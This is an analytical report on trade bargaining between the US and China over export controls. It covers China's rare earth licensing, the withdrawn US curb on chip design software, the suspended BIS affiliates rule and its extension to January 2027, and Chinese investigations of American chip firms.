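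China later acted against Japan, announcing new controls on dual-use exports to the country on 6 January 2026. However, *China's Use of Economic Punishment* (Gong, 2026) links the controls to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, not to chip equipment. According to CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*, they prohibit exports that could contribute to Japan's military capabilities, and China's broad definition of dual-use goods includes gallium, germanium and graphite.

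### Warning shots or preparation

Medeiros and Polk argue that China developed its new instruments gradually and tested them occasionally before using them heavily. China's increasingly fast replies to American rules fit this account, as does the extraterritorial ban, which came just two days after the regulations that made it possible took effect. If they are right, the ministry was learning how to run an export control system, and the early curbs could serve that purpose even if Washington ignored them. It may therefore be a mistake to judge those curbs by whether they stopped the next American rule.

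Wachtmeister disagrees about the main purpose. He infers from the tit-for-tat timing that China primarily wanted to deter further technology controls, or at least to send that signal. He also allows for other motives, such as keeping profitable manufacturing at home and slowing Western rearmament. His figures lend some support to the manufacturing motive, since exports of raw gallium fell by two thirds while exports of more processed gallium fell by only 4%.

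If China meant the curbs to deter the United States, its approach was odd. The ministry publicly denied that the licences had a target, and it cut off direct sales of gallium and germanium to the United States at the start. After that, the United States could see nothing to gain from restraint, and China's main remaining threat in those two metals was stricter policing of third countries.

Chinese records could show whether China meant the mineral curbs to deter Washington or planned to impose them regardless. Private messages to Washington before October 2023 or December 2024 would show an attempt at deterrence if they named a rule and a penalty, as the warnings to Tokyo did. So would a pattern of granting export licences more readily while Washington held off on new rules and less readily when it did not. Drafts of the curbs that predate the American rules that supposedly provoked them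 would suggest that China had planned to act anyway, particularly if the ministry had already set a date. But officials could have prepared a curb as a threat to hold in reserve, so the drafts would also have to show that they meant to impose it whatever Washington did.

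## Rare earth licensing and the withdrawn ban on chip design software

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made with them. Many foreign factories could run for only a few weeks without these materials. China was responding to the "Liberation Day" tariffs that President Trump had announced two days earlier, not to a chip rule. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) lists the licensing among several Chinese responses to the tariffs. By July the resulting shortage had brought US export controls into the trade talks, and Washington had imposed and then withdrawn a curb on sales of chip design software to China.

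### How a permit requirement became a shortage

In *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), China's Ministry of Commerce cited national security and non-proliferation in requiring export permits for the seven metals, their alloys and compounds, samarium-cobalt magnets, and neodymium magnets containing terbium or dysprosium. The measure was mild on paper, since it banned no exports and named no country. The risk consultancy RANE explains that magnets with terbium or dysprosium keep their strength at high temperatures, which makes them hard to replace in cars and aircraft.

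The rule took effect on the day the ministry issued it, so exporters had no time to obtain permits in advance. They had to document the end use of every shipment, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. Some companies considered that information sensitive. CLEPA, the European association of car parts makers, estimated that by early June the Chinese authorities had approved only about a quarter of several hundred applications.

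Customs checks also delayed goods that needed no licence. All rare earth magnets share one customs code, whatever they contain, and the ministry's announcement allows officers to hold a shipment while they question the exporter's declaration. SMM's *Rare earth permanent magnets' exports in May 2025 hit a new historical* (2025), an analysis by a Shanghai metals data firm, cites this as a main reason exports kept falling in May.

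China's total magnet exports halved in April, as a Reuters report in GDN Online noted, and more than halved again in May, to 1,238 tonnes. That was 74% lower than a year earlier and the lowest monthly figure since February 2020. Shipments to the United States fell even faster. The table lists them alongside the main events of the dispute. Its Chinese customs data come from SMM for January to May, Caixin Global's *China, U.S. Race to Deny the Other Economic Leverage* (2025) for June, and S&P Global's *Chinese exports of rare earth magnets rebound in July* (2025) for July.

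| Month in 2025 | Magnets shipped to the US (tonnes) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| January to March, monthly average | 622 | No licensing |
| April | 246 | Licensing begins on 4 April |
| May | 46 | Geneva truce on 12 May; US software curb from 23 May |
| June | 353 | London talks on 9 and 10 June |
| July | 619 | US withdraws the software curb on 2 July |

Tariffs discouraged purchases of Chinese goods in general until mid-May, so they may explain part of the drop in exports to the United States. They cannot explain why exports to the rest of the world also collapsed. By July, total exports had recovered to about 5,580 tonnes.

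The shortage affected car factories first. Ford idled the Chicago plant that makes its Explorer for a week in May. At first, the company said it had brought forward a planned week of downtime because of a supply disruption, which it declined to describe (Ritenbaugh, *Supply chain issue temporarily halts Ford assembly plant*, 2025). Frank Mrvan, a congressman from Indiana, told a House hearing on 7 May that Ford lacked critical minerals for its braking systems (Argus Media, *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant*). Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, confirmed the cause in an interview on 13 June, saying "We have had to shut down factories" (Fortune, *Ford CEO says rare earth supply is day to day*, 2025).

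Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift at its Sagara plant in Japan on 26 May, and planned to resume partly on 13 June and fully on 16 June, Japan Today (2025) reported. Suzuki mentioned only a shortage of components, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the rare earth restrictions were the cause (*Suzuki halted Swift production due to China's rare earth curbs, say sources*, 2025). CLEPA's *Urgent action needed as China's export restrictions on rare earths disrupt European* (2025) reported that several parts plants and production lines in Europe had closed by 4 June, but did not name them.

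China's earlier mineral curbs had no comparable effect, partly because traders could reroute the banned metals through other countries. The April licensing applied to every destination, which prevented rerouting but also hurt companies in countries that had no part in the tariff dispute. Carmakers could not finish cars without magnets, and those that ran out could not get more by paying a higher price.

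American carmakers and their suppliers complained to the government early. According to Caixin Global's chronology, the Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association wrote to senior officials on 9 May to warn that the restrictions could affect US car production. Ford Authority's *Ford-Backed Group Says U.S. Plants Could Shut Down Within Weeks* (2025) quotes a warning from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, of lower output "or even a shutdown of vehicle assembly lines". So the US government knew about the shortage before the Geneva talks ended and two weeks before it restricted any design software.

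### The Geneva truce breaks down

American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva and issued a joint statement on 12 May pausing most of their countries' retaliatory tariffs for 90 days. China also promised to "suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April (quoted by RANE).

Washington apparently took this to mean that China would export rare earths freely again. But neither the joint statement nor the White House fact sheet addressed export controls, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out. The wording left Beijing room to argue that the promise didn't cover its licensing, since the licensing applied to all countries and its official purpose was non-proliferation.

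China stayed in the truce but issued permits slowly. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* interprets the delay as a deliberate attempt to bring the United States back to the negotiating table. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, complained in late May that critical minerals were not arriving "as they were supposed to be doing". A new licensing office facing hundreds of applications could also have been slow without any instruction to stall, and the harm to Japanese and European firms fits that explanation. It fits less well with RANE's observation that approvals began to speed up in the days before the next round of talks, which suggests that Beijing could control the pace when it had a reason to.

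Around the day of the joint statement, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably developed or produced them in breach of those controls. China said that the warning and the later technology restrictions violated the Geneva agreement. Each government could therefore present its next move as a response to the other's bad faith.

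### Washington's reply

On 23 May, BIS wrote to Cadence and to Siemens, whose software business is based in Texas. They are two of the three companies that dominate electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design chips. The third, Synopsys, received its letter on 29 May. CSIS dates the order to 28 May, five days after the first letters.

BIS used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular goods. The letter binds only the recipient, and BIS can issue or withdraw it without publishing a rule. Cadence's letter required a licence for two categories of design software and technology if any party to the sale was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere, according to the filing quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*. BIS cited an "unacceptable risk" that the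 software would be put to military use. It had traditionally used such letters to restrict sales to named buyers. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) described treating a whole country as the diversion risk as new, although BIS had done something similar with Nvidia's H20 chip in April.

Synopsys told its staff to stop sales and services in China and take no new orders. It also blocked Chinese customers from its support website, according to an internal letter described in Free Malaysia Today's *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025). The three companies together held more than 70% of the Chinese market, so their customers had few alternatives. But Chinese engineers could keep using the software installed on their own machines, without updates, patches or support.

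The two sides' restrictions therefore took effect at different speeds. A factory short of magnets had to stop within weeks, while a chip designer with installed software could keep working for some time. The software curb might have done China serious harm over several years, but the dispute lasted only six weeks, and in that time the magnet shortage was the more urgent problem.

Washington restricted other goods at about the same time, including jet engine parts, chemicals, nuclear materials and ethane, a natural gas component that Chinese petrochemical plants use as a raw material. Tankers full of ethane waited at American ports for permission to sail to China. On 28 May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the government would also "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students.

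The software companies stood to lose significant revenue, but not enough to force a quick reversal of the ban. China supplied 11% of Cadence's revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 9% in the second, its finance chief said in the company's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The second-quarter share comes to about $115 million. Sales elsewhere more than made up for the loss, and Cadence raised its forecast for the year. Synopsys had earned $157.5 million in China in the three months to April, about a tenth of its revenue, and suspended its financial forecasts when it received the letter.

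TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly to Cut 10% Staff by FY26* (2025) reports that China still accounted for 14.2% of Synopsys's sales in the quarter to July. Synopsys nevertheless said that the damage had outlasted the curb, because Chinese customers had become wary of multi-year commitments. This is a drawback of using export controls as a temporary weapon, because customers learn that their supplier may have to cut them off again.

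### The London exchange

Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. Before the talks, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would make concessions on some semiconductor technology but not on highly advanced chips such as Nvidia's. Trump reportedly authorised the negotiators to offer such concessions to ease the magnet shortage.

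Trump announced the deal on 11 June. He wrote that China would supply magnets and any necessary rare earths "up front", and that the United States would provide what it had agreed to, including access to American universities for Chinese students. He did not mention design software. CSIS reported that under the deal the United States would keep duties totalling 55% on Chinese goods, and China would charge 10% on American goods.

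In late June, both governments described a deal to ease export restrictions on each other. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States would "take down our countermeasures" in return for rare earths. On 27 June, China's Ministry of Commerce said that it would approve applications for eligible controlled items, and that Washington would lift "a series of restrictive measures" in return. Neither statement named chip design software, but the steps the United States then took left little doubt that it was part of the deal.

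BIS withdrew its letters on 2 July. Synopsys (2025) announced that the restrictions "have now been rescinded, effective immediately", and Cadence received the same message. The next day Siemens, in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025), said it had restored full access and resumed sales and support. Public reports that day said Washington had also lifted the restrictions on ethane and jet engines. A few days later, Export Compliance Daily still described the status of some aircraft equipment as unclear in *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025).

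BIS withdrew the May letters in full but left its other restrictions in place. It reminded Enterprise Products, an energy company that had received a similar letter, that all other BIS licensing rules still applied. The same was true for the software companies, which could again sell the products covered by the May letters, but not those that BIS had restricted in 2022 and 2024 because of their use in advanced chips. The warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, issued in the same weeks, also stayed in force, although Beijing had objected to it.

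### Did magnets buy the reversal?

The episode meets two of the tests for a Chinese success. The United States withdrew its restriction on chip design software after China's countermeasure, and officials of both governments described a trade at the time. It is harder to judge how much the United States gave up, because the restriction had been in place for less than six weeks.

The argument that the US withdrew the ban to obtain magnets starts with the May letters, in which BIS declared that the software posed an unacceptable risk of military use. BIS later dropped the requirement without claiming that the risk had changed. If officials believed their own reasoning, they gave up a security measure because American factories needed magnets.

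The usual rival explanations are also weak here. Nothing in the public record shows that lobbying by the software companies ended the curb, and Cadence's results suggest that it could have endured a longer one. A tariff bargain does not explain much either, because RANE judged that Beijing could cope with the existing duties for the time being and had shifted its priority to the technology restrictions. The known lobbying came from the car industry, which wanted magnets and had no particular interest in design software. That lobbying was a result of Chinese pressure, so it is not a separate explanation.

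The opposing case is that Washington imposed the curb to trade it away. Lutnick came close to saying so on 11 June, in a television interview quoted in *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a Bloomberg report published by Transport Topics. He said that when China used magnets as leverage, the United States had to respond with a measure of its own, and that it was strong enough to "annoy you back equally". The admission was awkward because the department he headed had justified the letters by military risk.

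The way Washington imposed the curbs supports his view. Commerce imposed some of them without telling other agencies that normally help make such decisions, and it notified the software companies over six chaotic days. The curbs also covered ethane, which is hard to explain as chip policy. Washington then agreed to remove only measures from the previous month or so. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that it would lift at least some of them if China approved all the mineral licences for American companies, and might add new ones if China did not.

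China also delivered first. Magnet shipments to the United States rose more than sevenfold in June, before BIS withdrew any of its software letters, and Lutnick said the United States would lift its measures once the rare earths arrived. On this evidence, the United States compelled China at least as much as the reverse.

The bargaining-chip account is incomplete because the terms made public in May referred only to military risk and contained no offer to lift the software restrictions. American officials may have made that offer privately, but the public evidence for it dates from June, when the restrictions were already in place and the magnet shortage was at its worst. Some officials may therefore have wanted to keep the restrictions, even if others saw them as a bargaining chip.

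On balance, the bargaining-chip account explains the software reversal better. It fits the haste, the odd selection of goods and the order of delivery, and a cabinet member's statement supports it. But it does not show that China's countermeasure failed, because the United States had to impose and then withdraw a new restriction to recover the rare earth supply it had in March.

By mid-July, all the US chip controls that predated the dispute were still in force. Magnet shipments had returned to their 2024 average, but China had kept the licensing system that had interrupted them. The episode therefore counts as a case of China compelling the United States to withdraw a measure less than six weeks old. It is weak evidence that China could reverse a control that the United States had built up over years and meant to keep.

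### Export controls enter the trade talks

Washington had traditionally told Beijing that its national security controls were not negotiable. The one well-known exception was in 2018, when Trump lifted a ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, at Xi's personal request, and complained on Twitter that too many jobs in China had been lost. That decision was a favour to a single company, but in London the two governments bargained over restrictions on whole categories of goods, and American officials said so openly.

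In London, Beijing obtained the link between export controls and trade that it had long wanted from Washington. Export controls had not been under negotiation in Geneva. Greer said that the London talks were entirely about "getting to full compliance" with the Geneva agreement, which would mean that the United States had only used temporary pressure to enforce a promise and had conceded nothing. Even on that account, Washington had linked the controls to trade.

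The effective ban on the best AI chips was not up for negotiation, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was urging Washington to reverse it. Some advocates of a hard line on China were relieved that the administration had offered to lift measures they considered less important, but they worried more about the next negotiation. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official, said he had no strong view on whether the May curbs mattered for security. He was concerned that the United States had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls", and that China and other countries would keep pushing for more concessions.

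The new link could also affect rules that Washington had not yet issued. Even before the London meeting, officials were debating how to time a draft rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies so that it would not disrupt the talks. A security agency that has to consider the schedule of trade talks may delay a rule even if Beijing makes no specific threat.

China could still use its rare earth licensing to restrict exports. A European business chamber in China complained in September that licence approvals had slowed again. Fewer than a quarter of the some 140 applications it was following had succeeded, StratNews Global reported, although total magnet exports had risen sharply since June. Chris Berry, a battery metals consultant, told S&P Global that nothing was stopping China from cutting exports again. RANE suspected that Beijing would also limit how much most companies could buy,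 to keep them from stockpiling against another cut-off.

In June, RANE forecast that the arrangement would break down because many officials in the administration and Congress wanted tighter technology controls. It expected Washington to eventually impose a measure that Beijing considered a breach of the deal. China would then have even more reason to restrict rare earths again, because the United States had already made concessions once.

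## The affiliates rule and its suspension

The breakdown RANE had forecast came in the autumn. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies that listed firms own, and ten days later China announced controls on goods that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths. Both governments suspended their measures in November. This episode offers better evidence than any other since 2022 that Chinese pressure reversed an American export control.

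### The gap in the Entity List

Before the affiliates rule, BIS applied a "legally distinct" standard. The restrictions covered a listed firm's branch offices, which are legally part of the firm, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. A listed firm could therefore set up a new company to do its buying, and once BIS discovered that company and added it to the list by name, the firm could set up another. BIS gave this risk of evasion as the main reason for the change, along with the work of issuing one rule after another to catch up (Federal Register, 2025).

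The affiliates rule closed this gap with an automatic 50% threshold, which BIS took from the Treasury's financial sanctions. Exporters must count indirect as well as direct stakes, and must add together the stakes of different listed firms. Suppose that A, X and Y are on the list and no other company is:

| Company | Owners | Calculation | Covered automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A owns 60% | 60% is above the threshold | Yes |
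| C | B owns 50% | B is now restricted, so its whole stake counts | Yes |
| D | X and Y own 30% each | 30% + 30% = 60% | Yes |
| E | A owns 45% | 45% is below the threshold | No |

The rule covers C even though A's economic share in it is only 30% (60% of 50%). BIS checks at each step whether the owner is restricted. If it multiplied the stakes along the chain instead, C would be exempt. When a listed firm sits above a chain of four companies, each half-owned by the one above it, the rule covers the last company, although the listed firm's economic share in it is about 6%.

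If listed companies together own at least 50% of a firm but face different restrictions, the strictest set applies to that firm. A firm in which they own less than 50% is free of the restrictions, but BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign and investigate further. BIS also asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower than 50%.

The rule moved much of the work from the government to exporters, who now had to find out who owned their customers. BIS could penalise them for an unlawful sale even if they had not known about the owner. An exporter who could not establish the ownership percentage had to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exemption. A subsidiary could ask for an exclusion, but the committee that runs the Entity List had to approve it unanimously. A temporary permit allowed certain transactions with affiliates until 28 November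 2025.

### How many companies the rule added

The published estimates of how many companies the rule covers come from firms that sell ownership data and have a commercial interest in large numbers. WireScreen (2025) identified more than 20,000 Chinese entities covered by the rule, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties already on the Entity List. The total includes companies that have closed or lost their registration, so the number of active buyers is smaller. WireScreen also found that only about a third of Entity List companies had an active subsidiary above the ownership threshold.

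Before the rule came out, Kharon, a competitor, estimated that it would cover thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions. The Entity List then had 3,396 parties, including Russian and other non-Chinese ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) that suspending the rule would reduce licence applications by 245 over the year, a much smaller number than these figures suggest. The two kinds of estimate are compatible, because many subsidiaries buy nothing that needs a licence and a seller who expects a refusal may drop the customer. When BIS announced the rule, it said that it generally applies a presumption of denial to listed parties. The number of applications is therefore a poor measure of how much trade the rule would have stopped.

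### China's reply of 9 October

China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) issued six export control announcements on 9 October. They widened controls on rare earths and also covered synthetic diamonds and lithium battery materials, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) had the widest reach of the announcements. It required foreign companies to obtain a Chinese licence before sending certain goods between countries outside China, mainly rare earth magnets, components containing them, and sputtering targets, the pieces of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin films onto wafers. A foreign-made item needed a licence if controlled Chinese rare earths accounted for 0.1% or more of its value. For example, $10 of Chinese dysprosium in a $10,000 motor component would be enough. Items made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology also needed a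 licence.

MOFCOM said in advance that it would in principle refuse applications to export to foreign military users and to companies on its own control lists, including subsidiaries in which those companies held at least 50%. China's rule thus included an ownership test like the American one.

China's rule provided for case-by-case review of goods for developing or making advanced chips (logic chips at 14 nanometres or below and memory chips with 256 or more layers), of the machines and materials for making those chips, and of artificial intelligence research with potential military uses. On paper this was milder than the American presumption of denial, but it would have given Chinese officials a say over supplies to the most advanced chip factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

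The requirements for foreign-made goods were to begin on 1 December, about seven weeks after they were announced, whereas China's April licensing had taken effect the day it was issued. The delay gave foreign companies time to prepare. It also gave Washington a deadline, which Schelling considered necessary for compellence.

Pillsbury says the package "may have been issued in response" to the affiliates rule and other recent American listings, while MNI's *MOFCOM Touts 'Stable Supply Chains' After US Affiliate Rule Suspension* treats it as a response without qualification. The timing and the copied ownership test support that reading. But MOFCOM is unlikely to have drafted six technical announcements from scratch in ten days. It had probably prepared much of the package earlier, either to use at the next provocation or because it wanted such controls anyway.

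### From the tariff threat to Busan

Trump replied on 10 October by announcing an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November and export controls on "any and all critical software", according to E&E News' *Trump threatens trade war retaliation over China's rare earth move*. Earlier that day he had written that there "seems to be no reason" to meet Xi in South Korea as planned.

Trade negotiators worked out terms in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and the two presidents met as planned in Busan on 30 October. Each government then published its own account of the deal.

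The Chinese account is more direct about the exchange. MOFCOM grouped the main terms in three pairs: tariffs against tariffs, export controls against export controls, and shipping measures against shipping measures. In the second pair, the United States would suspend the "Affiliates Rule announced on September 29" for one year, and China would "suspend the implementation of relevant export control measures announced on October 9".

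The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), a fact sheet of 1 November, includes the same two suspensions but lists Chinese and American actions separately, so it does not show which concession was made in return for which. The American list does not include the threatened 100% tariff or software controls.

China suspended all six announcements from 7 November 2025 until 10 November 2026. The BIS stay took effect on 10 November 2025 and was to last until 9 November 2026. On 11 November, the Chinese ministry called the stay an "important step" in carrying out the Kuala Lumpur terms, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025). The ministry added that the two countries would keep discussing what should happen after the year ended.

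### Nexperia

The affiliates rule covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers, because it belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia at the end of September 2025, citing failings in its management, and China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. The block gave China a second way to put pressure on car production during the rare earth talks. It is uncertain how far the American rule prompted the Dutch decision.

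According to the White House, China promised "appropriate measures to ensure the resumption of trade" from Nexperia's factories. The list of US commitments includes no separate concession in return, but the suspension of the affiliates rule applied to Nexperia as well as every other company the rule had covered.

### What each side suspended and kept

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls suspended | Affiliates rule | The six announcements of 9 October 2025; the December 2024 ban on selling gallium and certain other materials to the United States |
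| Export controls kept | The Entity List itself; the core controls | Licensing of seven rare earths (April 2025) and of tungsten and four other metals (February 2025); the ban on dual-use exports to US military users |
| Tariffs | 10 points off the duties linked to fentanyl; a further 24% suspended; a 10% duty kept | Retaliatory duties on farm goods suspended; a further 24% suspended; a 10% duty kept |
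| Shipping | Measures against China's shipping industry suspended | Countermeasures suspended |

China also promised to buy American soybeans, to restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl, and to end its investigations of American chip companies.

The affiliates rule had been in force for six weeks when the United States suspended it, though the temporary permit had softened its effect. China suspended its requirements for foreign-made goods before they began.

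The controls each side kept were also unequal in their immediate effect. China kept its April 2025 licensing requirements, which had already stopped production at car factories and could be tightened again without a new rule. The United States kept controls that did far more to limit China's progress in chips, but they could not cause a comparable shortage within weeks.

### The promise of general licences

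The White House claimed a larger Chinese concession than the table shows. According to its fact sheet, China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to benefit American users and their suppliers, which meant "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023." If so, the deal restored the access to minerals that the United States had lost over more than two years of Chinese controls.

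MOFCOM did not promise general licences in its statement. Pillsbury found no mention of them in the ministry's later announcements either, and listed the April 2025 licensing rules as still in force. China was reportedly considering a system of approved end users that would exclude suppliers to the American military.

The negotiators may have privately agreed on general licences, but "removal" would be the wrong word for that, because the legal requirement would remain and the ministry could decline to renew a customer's general licence.

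Accounts of the fact sheet also disagree about which controls it covered. The South China Morning Post reported the effective removal of controls China imposed in April 2025 and in an October either before or after that. DocNova's *White House Fact Sheet on Economic & Trade Deal with China* gives the dates as April 2025 and October 2022. China introduced none of these mineral controls in October 2022, when the American chip controls began. The White House's own phrase "since 2023" fits the Chinese record better, because China began licensing gallium and germanium that year.

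### Why this is the strongest case for reversal

The order of events is consistent with a Chinese success. BIS issued the rule, China threatened damaging countermeasures, and BIS suspended the rule before the main countermeasures took effect. MNI describes the suspension as a key Chinese aim at Busan, so Washington gave up something Beijing had sought.

An official Chinese text also pairs the two measures. China had reason to present the outcome as an even trade, and the White House did not describe the exchange that way, but the fact sheet confirms both halves of it. The American law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025) likewise described the stay as part of an exchange.

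The bargaining-chip explanation is much weaker for the affiliates rule than for the curb on chip design software, which BIS imposed in haste and by private letter. BIS seems to have meant to keep the affiliates rule. It wrote the rule in consultation with the Defense, Energy, State and Treasury departments, gave it no end date, and raised the possibility of making it stricter. Officials were already discussing a draft in June. The rule addressed a problem of evasion that existed before the trade war, and its text contains no offer to lift it.

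In its notice of the stay, BIS did not find that subsidiaries had become less dangerous. It said only that it would "continue to evaluate" the security and foreign policy interests involved. Companies that found the ownership checks burdensome had reason to oppose the rule and may have lobbied in private, but BIS stated that it had not considered the public comments when it decided on the stay.

Other motives probably made the concession easier, but they do not explain why the Chinese text pairs the affiliates rule with the October controls and leaves farm purchases and fentanyl for a later paragraph. Trump wanted soybean sales and action on fentanyl, and he may have valued the meeting itself. Trade officials may also have disliked a rule that appeared a month before a summit, and welcomed a reason to shelve it.

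### Objections

The rule was only weeks old when it was suspended, so by mid-November the United States had lost nothing compared with August 2025. This limits the size of the Chinese success. But the loss is considerable compared with what would probably have happened without Chinese pressure, which is that the rule would have stayed in force and covered thousands of companies.

China also backed down, which makes it harder to tell whose pressure worked. It had announced a licensing system for goods made all over the world, and Trump had responded by threatening a 100% tariff. One reading is that the tariff threat made Beijing retreat, and that the United States suspended the affiliates rule as a small concession in return for a much larger Chinese one.

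How much China conceded depends on what it wanted the October controls for. If MOFCOM announced them to get rid of the affiliates rule, suspending them in return for a stay of the rule was the intended result, and China gave up little. If it wanted a permanent means of supervising foreign manufacturers, it postponed something valuable. Some evidence supports the second possibility. The package was far broader than a reply to an ownership rule needed to be, and MOFCOM said it would "study and refine specific plans" during the suspension, which suggests it had not given up on the controls.

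Both readings can be partly right. China created a new threat and traded it for the suspension of an American rule, while the United States used a tariff threat to limit its concessions. Both sides returned roughly to their positions of August 2025, except that each now had a prepared rule it could bring back. China obtained no change to the core controls, and the fact sheet contains none.

The remaining objection is that BIS suspended the rule rather than repealing it. The original notice included instructions to restore the rule on 10 November 2026 without any further decision. The strength of this objection depends on what Washington did when that date arrived.

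### The extension to January 2027

Washington postponed the affiliates rule. On 23 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China would extend their trade truce to 10 January 2027. Bessent had just met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, and Xi Jinping was arriving for a state visit. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that he and He had met "to see if we could do a bigger deal".

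Bessent said China was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on a separate pledge to buy other farm products. Washington extended the truce anyway, which suggests it did not want to reopen the dispute over a partial breach.

BIS published its extension on 9 November, one day before the affiliates rule was due to take effect again. The notice gives no security reason for the delay. It repeats that BIS had not considered the public comments, which by then were about a year old.

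The same day, MOFCOM extended the pause of its October controls to 10 January without giving further details, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Ma Tong (2026) reports in the state-run Global Times article *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that China also kept its 24% tariff and its port fees on American-linked ships suspended for two more months, and that the United States did the same with its measures against Chinese shipping. China's pause on the gallium ban runs slightly longer, to 27 January.

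The affiliates rule was in force for six weeks before it was suspended, and by 10 January the suspension will have lasted fourteen months. So far, it has had the same effect as a repeal for the companies concerned.

MNI warned in November 2025 that repeated renewals would make firms reluctant to commit to long-term trade, because either government could reverse course at short notice. MNI had yearly renewals in mind, so the concern is stronger for this two-month extension.

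Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported warm words but no settlement on AI chips or export controls. Scott Kennedy of CSIS had expected this. He said in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) that the main question was what conditions each side would set for going beyond January, and that the leaders might negotiate until the deadline. They were due to meet once more before the deadline, at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

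## Whether probes and blacklists of US firms moved Washington

According to the White House, China also promised in the Busan truce to end its investigations of US chip firms. It had opened several of these investigations since December 2024. Neither the investigations nor China's 2023 ban on some purchases from Micron, the American memory chip maker, is known to have changed a US export control. In the autumn of 2025, the investigations mainly gave Beijing something extra to offer in a deal about rare earths and the affiliates rule.

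### How a probe could work

A probe puts a company's Chinese revenue at risk, which gives the company a reason to ask Washington to relax the rule that provoked Beijing. If Washington agrees, China can close the case and lose little, since it is only ending a probe it started.

A dumping investigation burdens companies before any ruling. In October 2025 China's Commerce Ministry sent questionnaires to American makers of analog chips, which handle signals such as voltage and sound in cars and industrial machines. The ministry requested sensitive data on their Chinese sales and a comparison of their costs and profits in both countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Seeks Sensitive Data From US Firms in Semiconductor Probe* (2025). The duties that can follow a dumping case can be very high. In China Daily's example, a chip that sells for $400 at home and $100 in China has a dumping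 margin of 300%, because the $300 gap is three times the export price.

The Nvidia case is more directly connected to American policy. China's antitrust regulator accused Nvidia of breaking the terms of its $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, according to JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025). US export controls later required Nvidia to offer weaker chips in China than elsewhere. Nvidia told investors that the regulator had preliminarily found this to be unfair discrimination against Chinese customers. On that reasoning, Nvidia could not satisfy both governments unless one of them changed its rules.

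### Five actions and their timing

| Date | Target | Stated ground | Timing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2023 | Micron | Cybersecurity risks | Seven months after the first US chip controls | No repeal known |
| 9 Dec 2024 | Nvidia | Breach of the Mellanox conditions | One week after the US package of 2 December | Apparently open; Nvidia still listed it as a risk in August |
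| 13 Sep 2025 | US analog chip makers | Dumping | One day after 23 Chinese additions to the Entity List | No ruling or closure known |
| 13 Sep 2025 | US chip policy | Discrimination against Chinese firms | Same day as the dumping case | No outcome known |
| 10 Oct 2025 | Qualcomm | Failure to report its purchase of the Israeli firm Autotalks | Eleven days after the affiliates rule | No closure known |

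The dates suggest retaliation, and Beijing nearly said so in the dumping case. MOFCOM began its explanation by accusing Washington of abusing export controls, although dumping cases are formally about prices. The ministry also had negotiations in mind. It opened both September cases just before trade talks, as Fortune pointed out, and the finding against Nvidia came two days later.

Chinese chipmakers had their own reasons to want the dumping case. Their trade association said the American products held about 41% of the Chinese market. TrendForce, citing the Chinese outlet ijiwei, reported that the price of one Texas Instruments chip had fallen 46% in under three years, and that average gross margins on Chinese analog chips fell by a third in 2024. The investment research firm Bernstein noted that an earlier Chinese case against imported polysilicon, the raw material of solar cells, ended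 in duties of up to 57%, after which domestic producers came to dominate the industry. If Beijing wanted the same result for analog chips, it would give up more by dropping the case than the bargaining theory implies.

The probe of chip policy targeted the US government itself. It covered Washington's restrictions on Chinese chips, including those arising from a US trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, wrote that it was the first time China had used its Foreign Trade Law's provisions on discriminatory measures in the chip sector.

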